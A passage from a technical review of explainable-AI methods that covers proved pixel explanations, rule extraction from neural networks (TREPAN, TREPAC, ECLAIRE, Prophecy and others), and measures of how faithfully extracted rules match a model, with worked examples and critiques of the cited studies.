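For harder models, many solvers can output proofs that a small independent program can check. This check would catch a mistake in the solver's reasoning but not the tie-breaking bug, which was an error in the formula itself. The deployed network also rounds its calculations, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic can fail when two classes have almost the same score.

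### What a proved set of pixels tells a person

A correct explanation may still be of little use to a reader. For the fully connected digit network, FAME's average result amounts to a rule like "if these 225 pixels have exactly these values and no other pixel changes by more than 0.05, the network outputs 7". Hardly any other picture of a seven would satisfy it. In their tests of feature rankings, Létoffé and colleagues compared only the top five features because people can grasp only a few features.

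The choice of pixels also depends partly on the method. Testing the pixels in another order can give a different minimal set. Looser bounds leave more pixels fixed, so a pixel may appear in the explanation only because the tool couldn't prove it was unnecessary. If no allowed change can alter the class, the explanation is empty, which shows that the network is robust to those changes but doesn't explain why it classified the image as a seven.

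*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that correct explanations do not ensure understanding. Participants predicted the decisions of a simulated AI from explanations whose correctness the researchers controlled. Fewer people predicted well when the explanations were less correct. But even with fully correct explanations, only some participants did much better than chance, and some who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

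Those explanations resembled feature weights, so the experiment did not test proved sets of pixels. The user study of Anchors had better results, but it tested short rules with conditions people could read. A single pixel's brightness means little, and a proof about hundreds of pixels does not turn them into a concept such as "a horizontal bar at the top".

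## Extracting rules for a whole model

An auditor may want rules for every decision a model makes, but an exact rule set can be very long. For the lender that approves anyone who meets at least eight of 15 conditions, a complete set of sound rules needs 6,435 rules for approvals and another 6,435 for rejections. Most methods for whole models therefore produce a shorter set that agrees with the model on most inputs, and researchers report the rate of agreement, called fidelity.

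*Classification Rules Explain Machine Learning* (Cristani, Olvieri and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring the shortness of a rule set by its "volume", the number of rules times the length of the longest one. The four rules that fully describe the lender with three features have a volume of 8. When two rule sets agree with the model about equally well, Cristani and colleagues prefer the one with the smaller volume.

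### Queries, units or a mixture

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) sorted extraction methods by how much of the network they use. Pedagogical methods need only query access. They treat the network as a teacher, submitting inputs and learning rules from its outputs. Decompositional methods describe the network's individual units (artificial neurons) as rules and combine those rules. Eclectic methods mix the two approaches.

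In *Truth will come to light* (1998), Tickle, Andrews and colleagues revisited this scheme under the name "ADT taxonomy", and researchers still use it. The borders between its categories are not sharp. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* (1995), Thrun tested rules by passing ranges of values through the network's units, much as current tools compute bounds. This method requires the network's weights, yet later authors list it as pedagogical.

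### How TREPAN grows a tree

In 1995, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced TREPAN, which *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) counts as the first algorithm of its kind. It queries a network and builds a decision tree that imitates the answers. Each path through the tree is then a rule. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It submits the training inputs to the network and records the network's classes, which may differ from the true ones.
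2. It picks the node of the tree where another question could improve fidelity the most.
3. It invents further inputs that would reach this node and has the network classify them.
4. It chooses the question that best separates the classes.
5. It checks whether each new branch needs more questions, and returns to step 2.

For step 2, every unfinished node n has a priority:

priority(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

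Here reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those inputs on which the tree agrees with the network. Suppose 40% of inputs arrive at one node, where the tree agrees with the network on 90% of them, and 10% arrive at another, where it agrees on half. The priorities are 0.04 and 0.05, so TREPAN expands the second node first.

Step 3 keeps TREPAN from running short of data, as ordinary tree learners do. If a tree splits 303 patients evenly, only about 19 are left at each node after four questions, too few to choose a good fifth question. TREPAN adds invented inputs where needed, so that it has at least 1,000 inputs for choosing each question. However, it draws each feature separately from the values in the training data, so the invented inputs can include impossible combinations, such as a pregnant man. The tree may then waste questions on cases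 that never occur.

The questions in step 4 can have the form "are at least m of these n conditions true?", which researchers call an m-of-n split. For example, "at least 2 of a, not b, and c" means "(a and not b) or (a and c) or (not b and c)". A single m-of-n split can describe the lender with 15 conditions. TREPAN builds a split by starting with the best single condition and adding others one at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one, as long as the split improves. *A Survey of Neural Trees* notes that these splits make TREPAN harder to apply to data with many features, and several successors went back to ordinary questions.

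TREPAN stops extending a branch once it has established with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the inputs reaching it get the same class. As with Anchors, 59 matching answers in a row are enough, so a finished branch can still have counterexamples. Craven and Shavlik also limited trees to 15 questions, and branches cut short by this limit can be much less accurate.

They tested TREPAN on heart disease, votes in the US Congress, and two DNA tasks. The table compares the networks with the extracted trees and with trees that a standard program, C4.5, learned directly from the data.

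| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. For protein-coding DNA, the C4.5 tree used 155 questions. The promoter results also show why accuracy can't be used to measure fidelity. The extracted tree and the network differ by only three percentage points in accuracy, but they classify one input in seven differently.

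The networks had one hidden layer with at most 40 units, so these results are weak evidence about current models. The method still applies to them, since it only requires answers to queries.

### Trees with a guarantee

TREPAN's confidence test applies to one branch at a time. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, wanted a guarantee for the whole tree of the "probably approximately correct" kind that pacX gives for a formula. Their algorithm, TREPAC, labels m random inputs with the model's answers and grows a tree from them. Suppose the tree gets at most k of the m inputs wrong. Their theorem then states that its fidelity is at least 1 − ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if m is at least k/ε and

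m ≥ (1/ε) × ( ln( |H| (k + 1) ε^(1−k) / δ ) + k ) + k

Here |H| is the number of different trees the algorithm could return. A larger |H| makes it more likely that a bad tree fits the sample by luck.

The proof seems to contain a slip, because it treats ε as at least ε⁰, which is 1. For a tree with three questions and no mistakes, the theorem gives 124 inputs where the textbook formula gives 133. An exact calculation shows that this case needs only 119, so 124 is still enough.

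Ozaki and colleagues applied TREPAC to four language models from the BERT family, which fill in missing words. Each test sentence had a blank for its subject, followed by words such as "was born after 1970 in Africa and is a singer". They varied the period of birth, the place and the occupation, and recorded whether the model ranked "he" or "she" higher for the blank. They set ε to 0.2 and δ to 0.1, which guarantees a fidelity of at least 80% with 90% confidence.

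| Questions in the tree | Sentences needed, no mistakes allowed | Up to 5 mistakes | Up to 10 | Up to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 124 | 204 | 277 | 349 |
| 6 | 201 | 280 | 353 | 425 |
| 10 | 257 | 336 | 409 | 481 |
| 18 | 321 | 401 | 474 | 546 |

The guarantee applies only if the tree stays within the permitted number of mistakes. Trees needed 18 questions to make no mistakes on the sample for all four models, and at least ten to make no more than five.

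Occupation mattered most. The rule that predicts "she" for nurses accounted for half of the common rules in the extracted trees. Rules that predict "he" for industrialists, footballers and boxers accounted for 18%, 16% and 12%. These results agree with an earlier study of the same models that used a different algorithm.

The experiment demonstrates the method on a problem that didn't require it. Five periods, nine places and eight occupations make only 360 sentences, so querying all of them would have given an exact answer with less work than the largest samples took. As with pacX, the guarantee is also too loose to support any single rule. Each occupation appears in only 12.5% of the sentences, so a tree could misclassify every sentence about a nurse and still have a fidelity above 80%.

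### From units to rules

The decompositional route starts with a single unit. A simple unit adds up its weighted inputs and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose one fires when

3a + 3b + 3c > 5

where a, b and c are each 1 if true and 0 if false. One true input gives a total of 3, which is too low, and two give 6. The unit therefore fires exactly when at least 2 of a, b and c are true. Written as ordinary rules, this is "a and b", "a and c" or "b and c".

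In a deeper network, a, b and c may themselves be units, and the rules should be written in terms of the network's inputs. If each of the three is true when at least two of its own three inputs are true, there are three ways to make a true and three ways to make b true, so "a and b" becomes 3 × 3 = 9 rules. The other two pairs also give 9 rules each, for a total of 27. Each further layer of this kind squares the number of rules and multiplies the result by three.

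| Layers | Inputs | Rules for "the last unit fires" | Literals per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 27 | 4 |
| 3 | 27 | 2,187 | 8 |
| 4 | 81 | 14,348,907 | 16 |

None of these rules is superfluous, because each covers an input that no other rule covers. There are so many rules because the hidden units have been eliminated. If the hidden units are kept, 40 statements of the form "at least 2 of these 3", one per unit, are enough to describe the four-layer network. But most of those statements are about units that mean nothing to a reader.

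The example is also unusually simple, because most units in current networks output a range of values instead of either firing or not. Craven and Shavlik objected that the decompositional algorithms of their time had to assume every hidden unit was close to an on-off switch, and typically produced rule sets far too complex to understand.

### DeepRED and ECLAIRE

DeepRED handles graded outputs by learning thresholds from data. It trains decision trees to predict the network's class from the last hidden layer, which gives rules such as "if unit 4 is above 0.7 and unit 9 is below 0.2, reject". It then trains more trees to predict each of these conditions from the previous layer, replaces the conditions with the resulting rules, and repeats this until the rules refer only to the inputs. An improved version, REM-D, uses a better tree learner and saves memory by substituting rules as soon as it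 finds them.

In both, the number of rules still multiplies, as in the table. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) traces this growth to replacing one condition at a time. If "unit 4 above 0.7" becomes five rules and "unit 9 below 0.2" becomes six, DeepRED has to combine them into 30 rules.

Their own method, ECLAIRE, replaces the whole pre-condition at once. It marks every training input for which both conditions are true and trains one tree to predict this mark from the input features. The paths that end in "true" become the new rules. ECLAIRE does this separately for each hidden layer and pools the results, so the numbers of rules add up instead of multiplying. With a standard tree learner, the running time grows at most in proportion to d × N³ × m, for d hidden layers, N training inputs and at most m units per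 layer. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that ECLAIRE produced more accurate and shorter rule sets than DeepRED and REM-D on tasks from breast cancer to particle physics, and needed far less computing.

ECLAIRE is fast, but its rules may not match the network. Each rule comes from two trees that both fit the training data only approximately, and the method doesn't check the result against the network's weights. The pooled rules can also contradict each other. ECLAIRE settles conflicts by majority vote, so an input can satisfy a rule for "reject" and still be classified as "approve". Anyone who quotes one rule as the reason for a decision has to check which other rules the input satisfies.

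### Proving rules about neurons

A rule's conditions can also apply to neurons inside the network. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool that finds such pre-conditions for one layer, usually close to the output. The tool runs the network on a dataset, records the neurons' values and trains a decision tree to predict the network's class from them. Each path that leads to a single class in the data becomes a rule. Marabou, the solver that VeriX+ uses, then tries to prove each rule.

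The proof covers only those inputs satisfying the pre-condition whose pixels and neuron values stay within the ranges found in the training images that fit the rule. If Marabou fails, Prophecy fixes the neuron values to those of one image and tries again. If that also fails, it fixes the pixels too. This last attempt always succeeds, but it only confirms the model's known classification of that one image.

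On a small network that reads handwritten digits, Marabou took 15 seconds to prove a 12-condition rule for the digit 5. The rule covers about 78% of the fives in the test data. It uses a layer with ten neurons, which are probably the network's scores for the ten digits. If so, the rule requires little more than a high score for 5 and low scores for the other digits. A rule for the digit 2, based on an earlier layer, covers 18% of the twos. In 20 minutes, Marabou ruled out six of the nine other digits as outputs and ran out of time on the remaining three.

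Gopinath and colleagues also tried the tool on CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions. They looked for rules that predict when CLIP confuses cars and trucks, using 497 images and 263,168 neuron values per image. With so many values, a tree can easily separate a few hundred images by chance. The best rule for mistakes had no counterexample in the training data, but on new images it was right only 36% of the time and found 8% of the mistakes.

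A condition on neuron values means little to an applicant or a patient. Such rules are more useful to engineers, who can use them to split a hard proof in two. They first prove that certain inputs produce a neuron pattern, then that the pattern produces the right output. They can reuse the second proof for other inputs that produce the same pattern.

### Global rules from abductive explanations

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (August 2026) describes a method that starts with a proved explanation for every decision and then looks for what those explanations have in common. The model chooses the topic of a scientific paper in a citation network by adding up weights for the words in that paper and in papers up to two links away. Because the model only adds, the deletion algorithm finds an abductive explanation quickly. The guarantee is narrower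 than usual because it covers removing words from the papers but not adding new ones.

These explanations name particular papers, so they rarely match each other. The program therefore replaces each paper's name with its distance in links. For example, a condition might be "the explanation uses the word 'insulin' from a paper one link away". A decision tree then learns to predict the model's class from these conditions, using at most 12 on each path.

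The table compares the results with those of LogicXGNN, which builds its conditions from the model's internal values and the pattern of links around each node.

| Network | Fidelity, new method | Rules | Fidelity, LogicXGNN | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| artificial network | 100% | 6 | 100% | 4 |
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

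The global rules lack the guarantee of the explanations they come from, because the tree only fits those explanations statistically. They are also hard to use for prediction, because checking a rule against a new paper requires the paper's abductive explanation, which the program can compute only after the model has classified the paper. The explanation keeps words that favour the chosen class, so the tree's input already strongly indicates that class. This probably accounts for part of the high fidelity. The explanations are also long. On PubMed, they average 629 word-paper pairs, with a maximum of 45,288.

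### Evolving a short rule set

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, September 2026) uses a genetic algorithm to evolve rule sets, much as LORE uses one to generate neighbours of an input. It evolves a population of 100 rule sets over 200 generations and measures each set's fitness by its agreement with the network. When several rules match an input, the program adds up the weights for each class. If none match, a default rule decides.

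Without a reward for brevity, the rule sets averaged between 39 and 197 conditions, depending on the dataset. Kodavanti and colleagues then rewarded short sets as well. The average fell from 39 conditions to 1.5 on breast cancer data, from 132 to 7 on heart disease data, and from 103 to about 6 on diabetes data. Accuracy barely changed and sometimes improved.

However, they report accuracy on the true diagnoses, not agreement with the network. For breast cancer, they trained a network on the 80% of patients with the least extreme measurements and tested it on the rest. The network was right about 75.9% of those patients and the short rule sets about 92.5%. The rules and the network must therefore disagree on at least 16.6% of the test patients, so the rules' fidelity to the network is at most 83.4%. The rules describe poorly how the network classifies unusual patients, though a doctor might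 reasonably prefer them to the network.

NeuroRule can also work without the original data by submitting random inputs to the network, but the resulting rules were usually less accurate on real patients. For heart disease, accuracy on typical patients fell from 90.0% to 83.5% in one test. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that these rules reproduce the network's erratic behaviour in regions where it had little training data. Capturing that behaviour may be an advantage for someone who wants to explain the network.

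### Networks that can be read as formulas

Another approach avoids extraction errors by training a network that already is a formula. It relies on Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. "x and y" has the value x + y − 1, or 0 if that is negative. "x or y" has the value x + y, or 1 if that is larger. A neuron can compute both exactly if its weights are −1, 0 or 1, its constant term is a suitable whole number, and it cuts off its output at 0 and 1. The lender with three features needs only two such neurons:

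h = income − debt, cut off at 0 and 1

approve = h + guarantor, cut off at 0 and 1

The first neuron computes "income and no debt", and the second adds "or guarantor".

Even with these weights, some neurons cannot be read this way. For example, the neuron for "at least 2 of a, b and c" has the form a + b + c − 1, which is neither a plain "and" nor a plain "or". The extraction procedure splits it into neurons with two inputs and keeps the closest match. One candidate is "(a or b) and c", which misses the case in which only a and b are true. Every other split also gets one of the eight cases wrong.

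*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) tests three ways to push a network's weights towards whole numbers during training, using six small datasets. The average accuracies ranged from 47% to 71%. One training method never produced whole-number weights on the breast cancer data. Another produced networks that gave the same answer to every input on five of the six datasets. The paper also gives a formula for heart disease that classifies 85% of the test patients correctly. This is hard to reconcile with the table of results, where the same training method has an accuracy of exactly 60% in all ten trials.

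Only one formula in the experiments matched its network exactly. It is for MONK-3, an artificial problem about robots, and accepts a robot unless it has a certain body shape or jacket colour. Its 2.8% of errors more likely come from a part of the MONK-3 rule that the network missed than from noise in the data, which is Leandro's explanation. The full rule also accepts robots with a green jacket, a sword and an octagonal body, and these make up 1 in 36 of all possible robots, or 2.8%.

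*IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger system with a similar trade-off and better results. Its detector for attacks on computer networks is trained to output ranges of normal traffic, which a program then compiles into rules. Because the rules themselves do the detecting, they cannot disagree with the detector. In the paper's tests of other methods, rules extracted from existing detectors disagreed with those detectors on up to 7.17% of the traffic. IDSForge scored at least 98.79% on six datasets on a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. But one of its rule sets has 15,850 rules, so an operator can read the reason for a single alert but not the whole detector. Neither approach helps explain a model that is already in use.

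### Rules from language models

A language model takes any text as input and gives a probability for every possible next word. Rule extraction has so far covered only parts of such models, narrow sets of sentences, or very small networks.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, studied GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. They looked at its attention heads, the components that combine information from different positions in a text. A separate program had broken down each head's output into "features", patterns that are active for some texts and inactive for others. The researchers used the weights to derive rules for when a feature becomes active, and found three types:

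- A skip-gram rule needs two words in order, with anything in between. One feature becomes active at "then" if "If" came earlier.
- An absence rule suppresses a feature. "Speaks" after the name of a Canadian city may promote "English", but not if the city is Montreal.
- A counting rule depends on which of two patterns occurs more often.

About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most of the features well. The fit was worse in later layers, which also needed more rules. Absence rules were common even in the first layer, and people tend to overlook these rules when they judge a feature from the texts that activate it.

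The test was fairly easy, because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with texts that didn't activate it at all. It also measured only whether the rules predict a feature, not what share of GPT-2's next-word predictions they reproduce. The study doesn't cover the model's other main layers, which process each position separately. Even so, it sampled 100 features from each of 144 heads, and 100 rules for each feature would make 1.44 million rules.

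Researchers have extracted a complete rule only from a tiny model. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to predict a row of cells that change according to XOR, a rule that outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Gray withheld one line of the rule's truth table from direct training, but the network could still infer it from predictions several steps ahead. An analysis of the network's internal circuits confirmed that it computes XOR exactly. Unlike people who examine a deployed language model, Gray knew which rule to look for.

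## Measuring whether extracted rules match the model

Gray knew the right rule in advance, but people who extract rules from a deployed model usually don't, so they can only compare the rules with the model. The usual measure is fidelity, the fraction of test inputs on which the rules and the model agree.

Suppose somebody describes the lender's model as "approve if guarantor, otherwise reject". This description agrees with the model on seven of the eight possible inputs, a fidelity of 87.5%. It wrongly rejects applicants with an income, no debt and no guarantor. They are the only applicants the model approves without a guarantor, so the description misses every such approval. If 60% of real applicants fit this profile, the description's fidelity on real applicants is only 40%.

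### Rare classes

Suppose a model rejects 200 of 10,000 applications. A single rule that always approves has a fidelity of 98%, although it can't explain any of the rejections. Another rule set finds 100 of the rejections but also rejects 100 applications that the model approves. It also disagrees with the model on 200 applications, so its fidelity is 98% too.

Per-class fidelity is the share of inputs the model assigns to a given class for which the rules give the same class. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure for data with a rare class.

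Another remedy is to compare the rules with a constant answer. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, defines a score for this, which for class labels becomes

skill = 1 − (rules' rate of disagreement with the model) / (constant answer's rate of disagreement)

A third measure, κ (kappa), corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance if the rules assigned the same number of inputs to each class at random:

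κ = (fidelity − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

| Measure | Always approve | Finds half of the rejections |
|---|---|---|
| fidelity | 98% | 98% |
| fidelity on approvals | 100% | 99% |
| fidelity on rejections | 0% | 50% |
| skill | 0 | 0 |
| κ | 0 | 0.49 |

Skill exposes the weakness of the constant rule but gives the second rule set no credit, because it depends only on the total number of disagreements. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) requires a κ of at least 0.8 to accept a rule as a faithful substitute for a model. The lender's two rules have a κ of 0.75, so they would fall below this threshold.

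Measuring fidelity on a rare class requires a large test set. If the model rejects about 2% of applications, a test set of 1,000 will contain only about 20 rejections. If the rules match 18 of those 20, fidelity on rejections is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%.

Rules can also match the model well on average but fail in a particular region. Burger trained simple models to imitate a neural network in the neighbourhoods of 50 points on its decision boundary. Their average skill was 0.74 across the whole neighbourhoods but only 0.26 close to the points.

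A fidelity score also depends on the test inputs. When Burger added random noise to people's financial records, about 73% of the results were impossible, for example because they had a negative capital gain. Most people have no capital gains or losses, and noise makes each zero negative half the time, so at least one of the two is negative in about three quarters of cases. A fidelity score from such inputs mostly measures how well the rules match the model on impossible records.

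### Matching the model and being right

Accuracy on true labels is the share of inputs the rules classify correctly, whatever the model predicts. It can be high even when fidelity is low, as with the short rule sets for breast cancer in the previous section.

Fidelity is also bound to be high when the model and the rule are both very accurate. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) extracted rules from language models that they had fine-tuned to classify texts. Their method reads words from a model's internal states, treats each word as a yes-or-no variable, and fits a rule to the model's decisions. On spam messages, the model classified 98.0% of the texts correctly and the rule 98.3%. The two can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the fidelity had to be at least 96.3%, and the measured value was 98.3%.

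Inputs that the model gets wrong are therefore a sharper test. Across six two-class tasks, there were 281 such inputs, and the rules repeated the model's mistake on 66.2% of them. Gao and colleagues then kept the same variables but refitted the rules to the true labels. Average fidelity barely changed, from 88.8% to 88.7%, and the refitted rules still repeated 63.7% of the mistakes. The variables come from inside the model, so they may carry its mistakes. Still, fidelity hardly distinguished rules fitted to imitate the model from rules fitted to the true labels.

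In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) examined whether a simple imitation of a model captures what makes the model predict well. The imitations were linear formulas rather than rules. For each dataset, Eshbaugh trained a network to predict a number, a linear formula to imitate the network, and another fitted directly to the data. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

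The first dataset was an artificial wavy curve with some noise. The network reached an R² of 0.98, while both formulas scored about −0.01. The imitation's R² against the network was also −0.01, so its fidelity score correctly showed that it had failed.

On medical insurance costs, the imitation matched the network closely, with an R² of 0.92. But it predicted the real costs with an R² of only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for the formula fitted to the data. The imitation lost more accuracy than the network had gained over that simple formula. If both formulas were the best possible fits on the same data, adding a linear correction to the network would raise its R² to about 0.98, so part of this surprisingly large gap may come from how Eshbaugh fitted or tested the models.

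For the third dataset, on Californian housing, Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80% of incomes and tested them on the lowest and highest tenths as well. The imitation's R² against the network was about 0.65 for middle and high incomes but 0.29 for low ones. For middle incomes, the imitation's typical error on real house prices was 0.72, compared with 0.52 for the network. For high incomes, its error was 0.84, compared with 0.93 for the network, so it predicted prices better than the network even though its fidelity was about the same as for middle incomes.

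If a model classifies 90% of cases correctly and a rule set with 95% fidelity to it classifies 85% correctly, then the model is right and the rules are wrong in every case where they disagree. These rules would not show an auditor why the model is more accurate than a simpler one.

### Length, overlap and conflict

The number of rules is an incomplete measure of a rule set's size because rules vary in length. In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, the rule set for the Citeseer network has 72 rules with an average of 9.5 conditions each, and the one for Cora has 77 rules with an average of 8.1. The Citeseer set takes longer to read despite having fewer rules, because it contains about 680 conditions in total, compared with about 620 for Cora.

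Two rules overlap if some input satisfies both, and they conflict if they also predict different classes. In the lender's complete set of four rules, two of the eight inputs satisfy two rules each, but both rules predict the same class. A new rule, "debt, so reject", would conflict with "guarantor, so approve" for the two applicants who have both a debt and a guarantor. The set's fidelity would then depend on how a program resolves the conflict, and a person who reads only one rule would need to know that rule's precision.

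*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) measures how far a reader can rely on the rule given for a decision. Its sufficiency score is the probability that another input covered by the same rule gets the same class from the model. For the applicant approved without a guarantor, the lender's matching rule is "no guarantor, so reject". Only one of the four inputs it covers is approved, so the score is 1/4. The average over all eight inputs is 13/16, or about 81%, which is lower than the fidelity of 87.5%.

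### What it takes to prove a rule set

Fidelity measured on a sample doesn't establish whether the rules match the model on other inputs. A program can check whether two decision trees agree on every input in polynomial time by comparing their leaves. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that the same check between one tree and an ensemble of trees is NP-hard, as Vidal and Schiffer proved in 2020.

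For neural networks, Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studied three properties:

- A rule applies to a network if every input that satisfies the rule's condition gets an output that satisfies its conclusion. For a classifier, this is soundness over the whole feature space.
- A set of rules is consistent if at least one network obeys them all.
- A set is exhaustive if, for every input, at most one output agrees with all the rules.

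Consistency and exhaustiveness are properties of the rules alone. "Approve if guarantor, otherwise reject" has both but is still wrong about the lender. But if every rule in an exhaustive set is true of a network, the set determines the network's output for every input. The set must also be consistent, because the network satisfies all of its rules.

Wurm considers four types of rule.

| Type | What the condition compares | Example |
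|---|---|---|
| propositional | single features with fixed limits | age below 30 and income above 900 |
| oblique | weighted sums of features with fixed limits | income at least twice the debt |
| m-of-n | the number of true conditions with a fixed number | at least 2 of 3 conditions |
| monotonicity | two inputs with each other | a higher income never turns an approval into a rejection |

Checking any of these is coNP-complete for ReLU networks, whose neurons output their total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The problem is in coNP because a false rule can be refuted with a short list of which neurons have a positive total and which of the rule's inequalities are true. With these fixed, the network is linear, and a program can quickly determine whether a matching counterexample exists. The list is used instead of the counterexample itself because the counterexample might need many decimal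 places.

To show that the problem is as hard as anything in coNP, Wurm turns the logic problem 3-SAT into a question about a rule. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to find truth values that make every clause true. The network has one input x between 0 and 1 for each variable. Let cut(t) be t with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 lowered to 1, which a few ReLU neurons can compute. The network then calculates

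"x is true" = cut(2x − 1)

"x is false" = cut(1 − 2x)

clause = cut(sum of its three literals)

output = sum of all q clauses − (q − 1), or 0 if this is negative

The rule to check is "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". The output reaches 1 only if every clause has the value 1, which requires at least one literal in each clause to be above 0. Rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 then gives truth values that satisfy the formula. Conversely, any truth values that satisfy the formula give an output of 1. The rule is therefore true exactly when the formula has no solution, so a fast method for checking every such rule would also solve 3-SAT.

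The rule in this proof is very simple, so keeping rules short doesn't remove the difficulty. Wurm's proof for networks of on-off units is less informative about extracted rules because it puts a hard logical formula into the rule's own condition and works with any network.

Wurm also proved that checking consistency or exhaustiveness is coNP-hard for the first three types. Many extracted rule sets avoid part of this difficulty. If every condition is a list of ranges, a program can find all conflicts by comparing rules in pairs, which takes 2,926 comparisons for 77 rules. The paths of a decision tree are consistent and exhaustive because every input follows exactly one of them, so only the comparison with the network remains.

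In practice, a solver can still determine whether many rules match the model, as it did for boosted trees and small digit-recognition networks. Each rule takes one query, and each answer remains valid even if the solver runs out of time on the next rule.

Wurm also proves that if a finite set of rules of the first three types is consistent and exhaustive for a ReLU network, the network must give the same output for every input. The proof is about numerical outputs, which can change slightly without breaking any rule. It doesn't cover class labels, and four rules are enough to determine all of the lender's decisions.

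### The same decisions from different features

*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives an example with two features that always have the same value in the data. The model uses only the second feature and the explanation uses only the first, yet fidelity is 100%. If the features later become independent and each is positive half the time, fidelity falls to 50%.

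Suppose the lender's past applicants with a guarantor are exactly the students. The rules "approve students" and "approve if guarantor" then give the same decision on every past application. Testing on that data can't distinguish the two rules, but querying the model about one student without a guarantor could.

Lakkaraju and colleagues measured how much fidelity drops when an explanation of a five-layer neural network is built with data from one state, school district or county and tested on data from another. They tested MUSE, an earlier method that summarizes a model as a set of rules, and their own method, ROPE, which looks for rules that still match the model when the inputs shift. In this experiment, ROPE produced a separate rule set for each cluster of similar people.

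| Prediction | MUSE, original group | MUSE, new group | ROPE, original group | ROPE, new group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| crime while on bail | 75% | 59% | 82% | 77% |
| graduation on time | 66% | 51% | 73% | 71% |
| diabetes | 79% | 61% | 84% | 78% |

MUSE lost 21% to 23% of its fidelity in the new groups, while ROPE lost only 3% to 7%. ROPE held up better on these real differences even though the researchers had prepared it for small changes to a few features and gave it no data from the new groups. Some loss of fidelity may be acceptable if the affected inputs never occur. Dasgupta and colleagues note that an explanation of an animal recognizer can ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia.

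Language models can also agree on answers for different reasons. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven models on yes-or-no questions about short texts. They deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much each model's answer shifted. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median agreement between pairs of models was 0.72 for the answers but 0.45 for the effects of the deletions.

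Gao and colleagues tested rules by deleting the words that mattered most according to a rule and checking whether the model's score moved in the predicted direction. It did so about 12 percentage points more often than when they deleted random words. This is evidence that the rules picked out words the model responds to, though deleting a word can affect several of the rule's variables at once.

They also trained a small separate program to predict the rule's variables from the text alone. When they trained it to match the model's decisions too, fidelity rose from 91.1% to 93.3%, but the program predicted the variables less accurately. The version with higher fidelity therefore gives a worse account of the model's internal states.

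### Size against fidelity

Rules that use more variables usually match a model better, with diminishing returns. In Gao and colleagues' tests, rules with one variable had an average fidelity of 76.7%, those with two had 81.1% and those with 16 had 88.8%. Always predicting the most common class would have matched between 50.0% and 57.2% of the model's decisions, depending on the task.

*ReasonX* (2026) varies the depth of decision trees that imitate a boosted-tree model of people's incomes. It also uses each tree to look for bias by counting how many of 1,000 people would get a different prediction if only their sex, or only their age and sex, changed.

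| Questions per path, at most | Rules, at most | Fidelity | Changed by sex alone | Changed by age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 92.1% | 6.9% | 13.2% |
| 4 | 16 | 94.0% | 5.2% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 32 | 94.8% | 4.8% | 10.1% |

Each extra question can double the number of rules, but the second extra question adds less than a percentage point of fidelity. A reader who wants an overview might reasonably stop at eight rules.

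Even 32 rules are too few for an audit. The largest tree's predictions depend on sex for 4.8% of people, but the tree disagrees with the model on 5.2%, so the model's real figure could be much higher or lower. An auditor with query access could skip the tree, change the sex in each record and check whether the model's prediction changes. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) warns that imitations with similar fidelity can differ in how fair they make a model appear, and describes comparing fidelity across groups of people as one check.

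### What to report

A report on extracted rules should state at least the following. The right-hand column gives the answers for "approve if guarantor, otherwise reject", assuming all eight inputs are equally likely.

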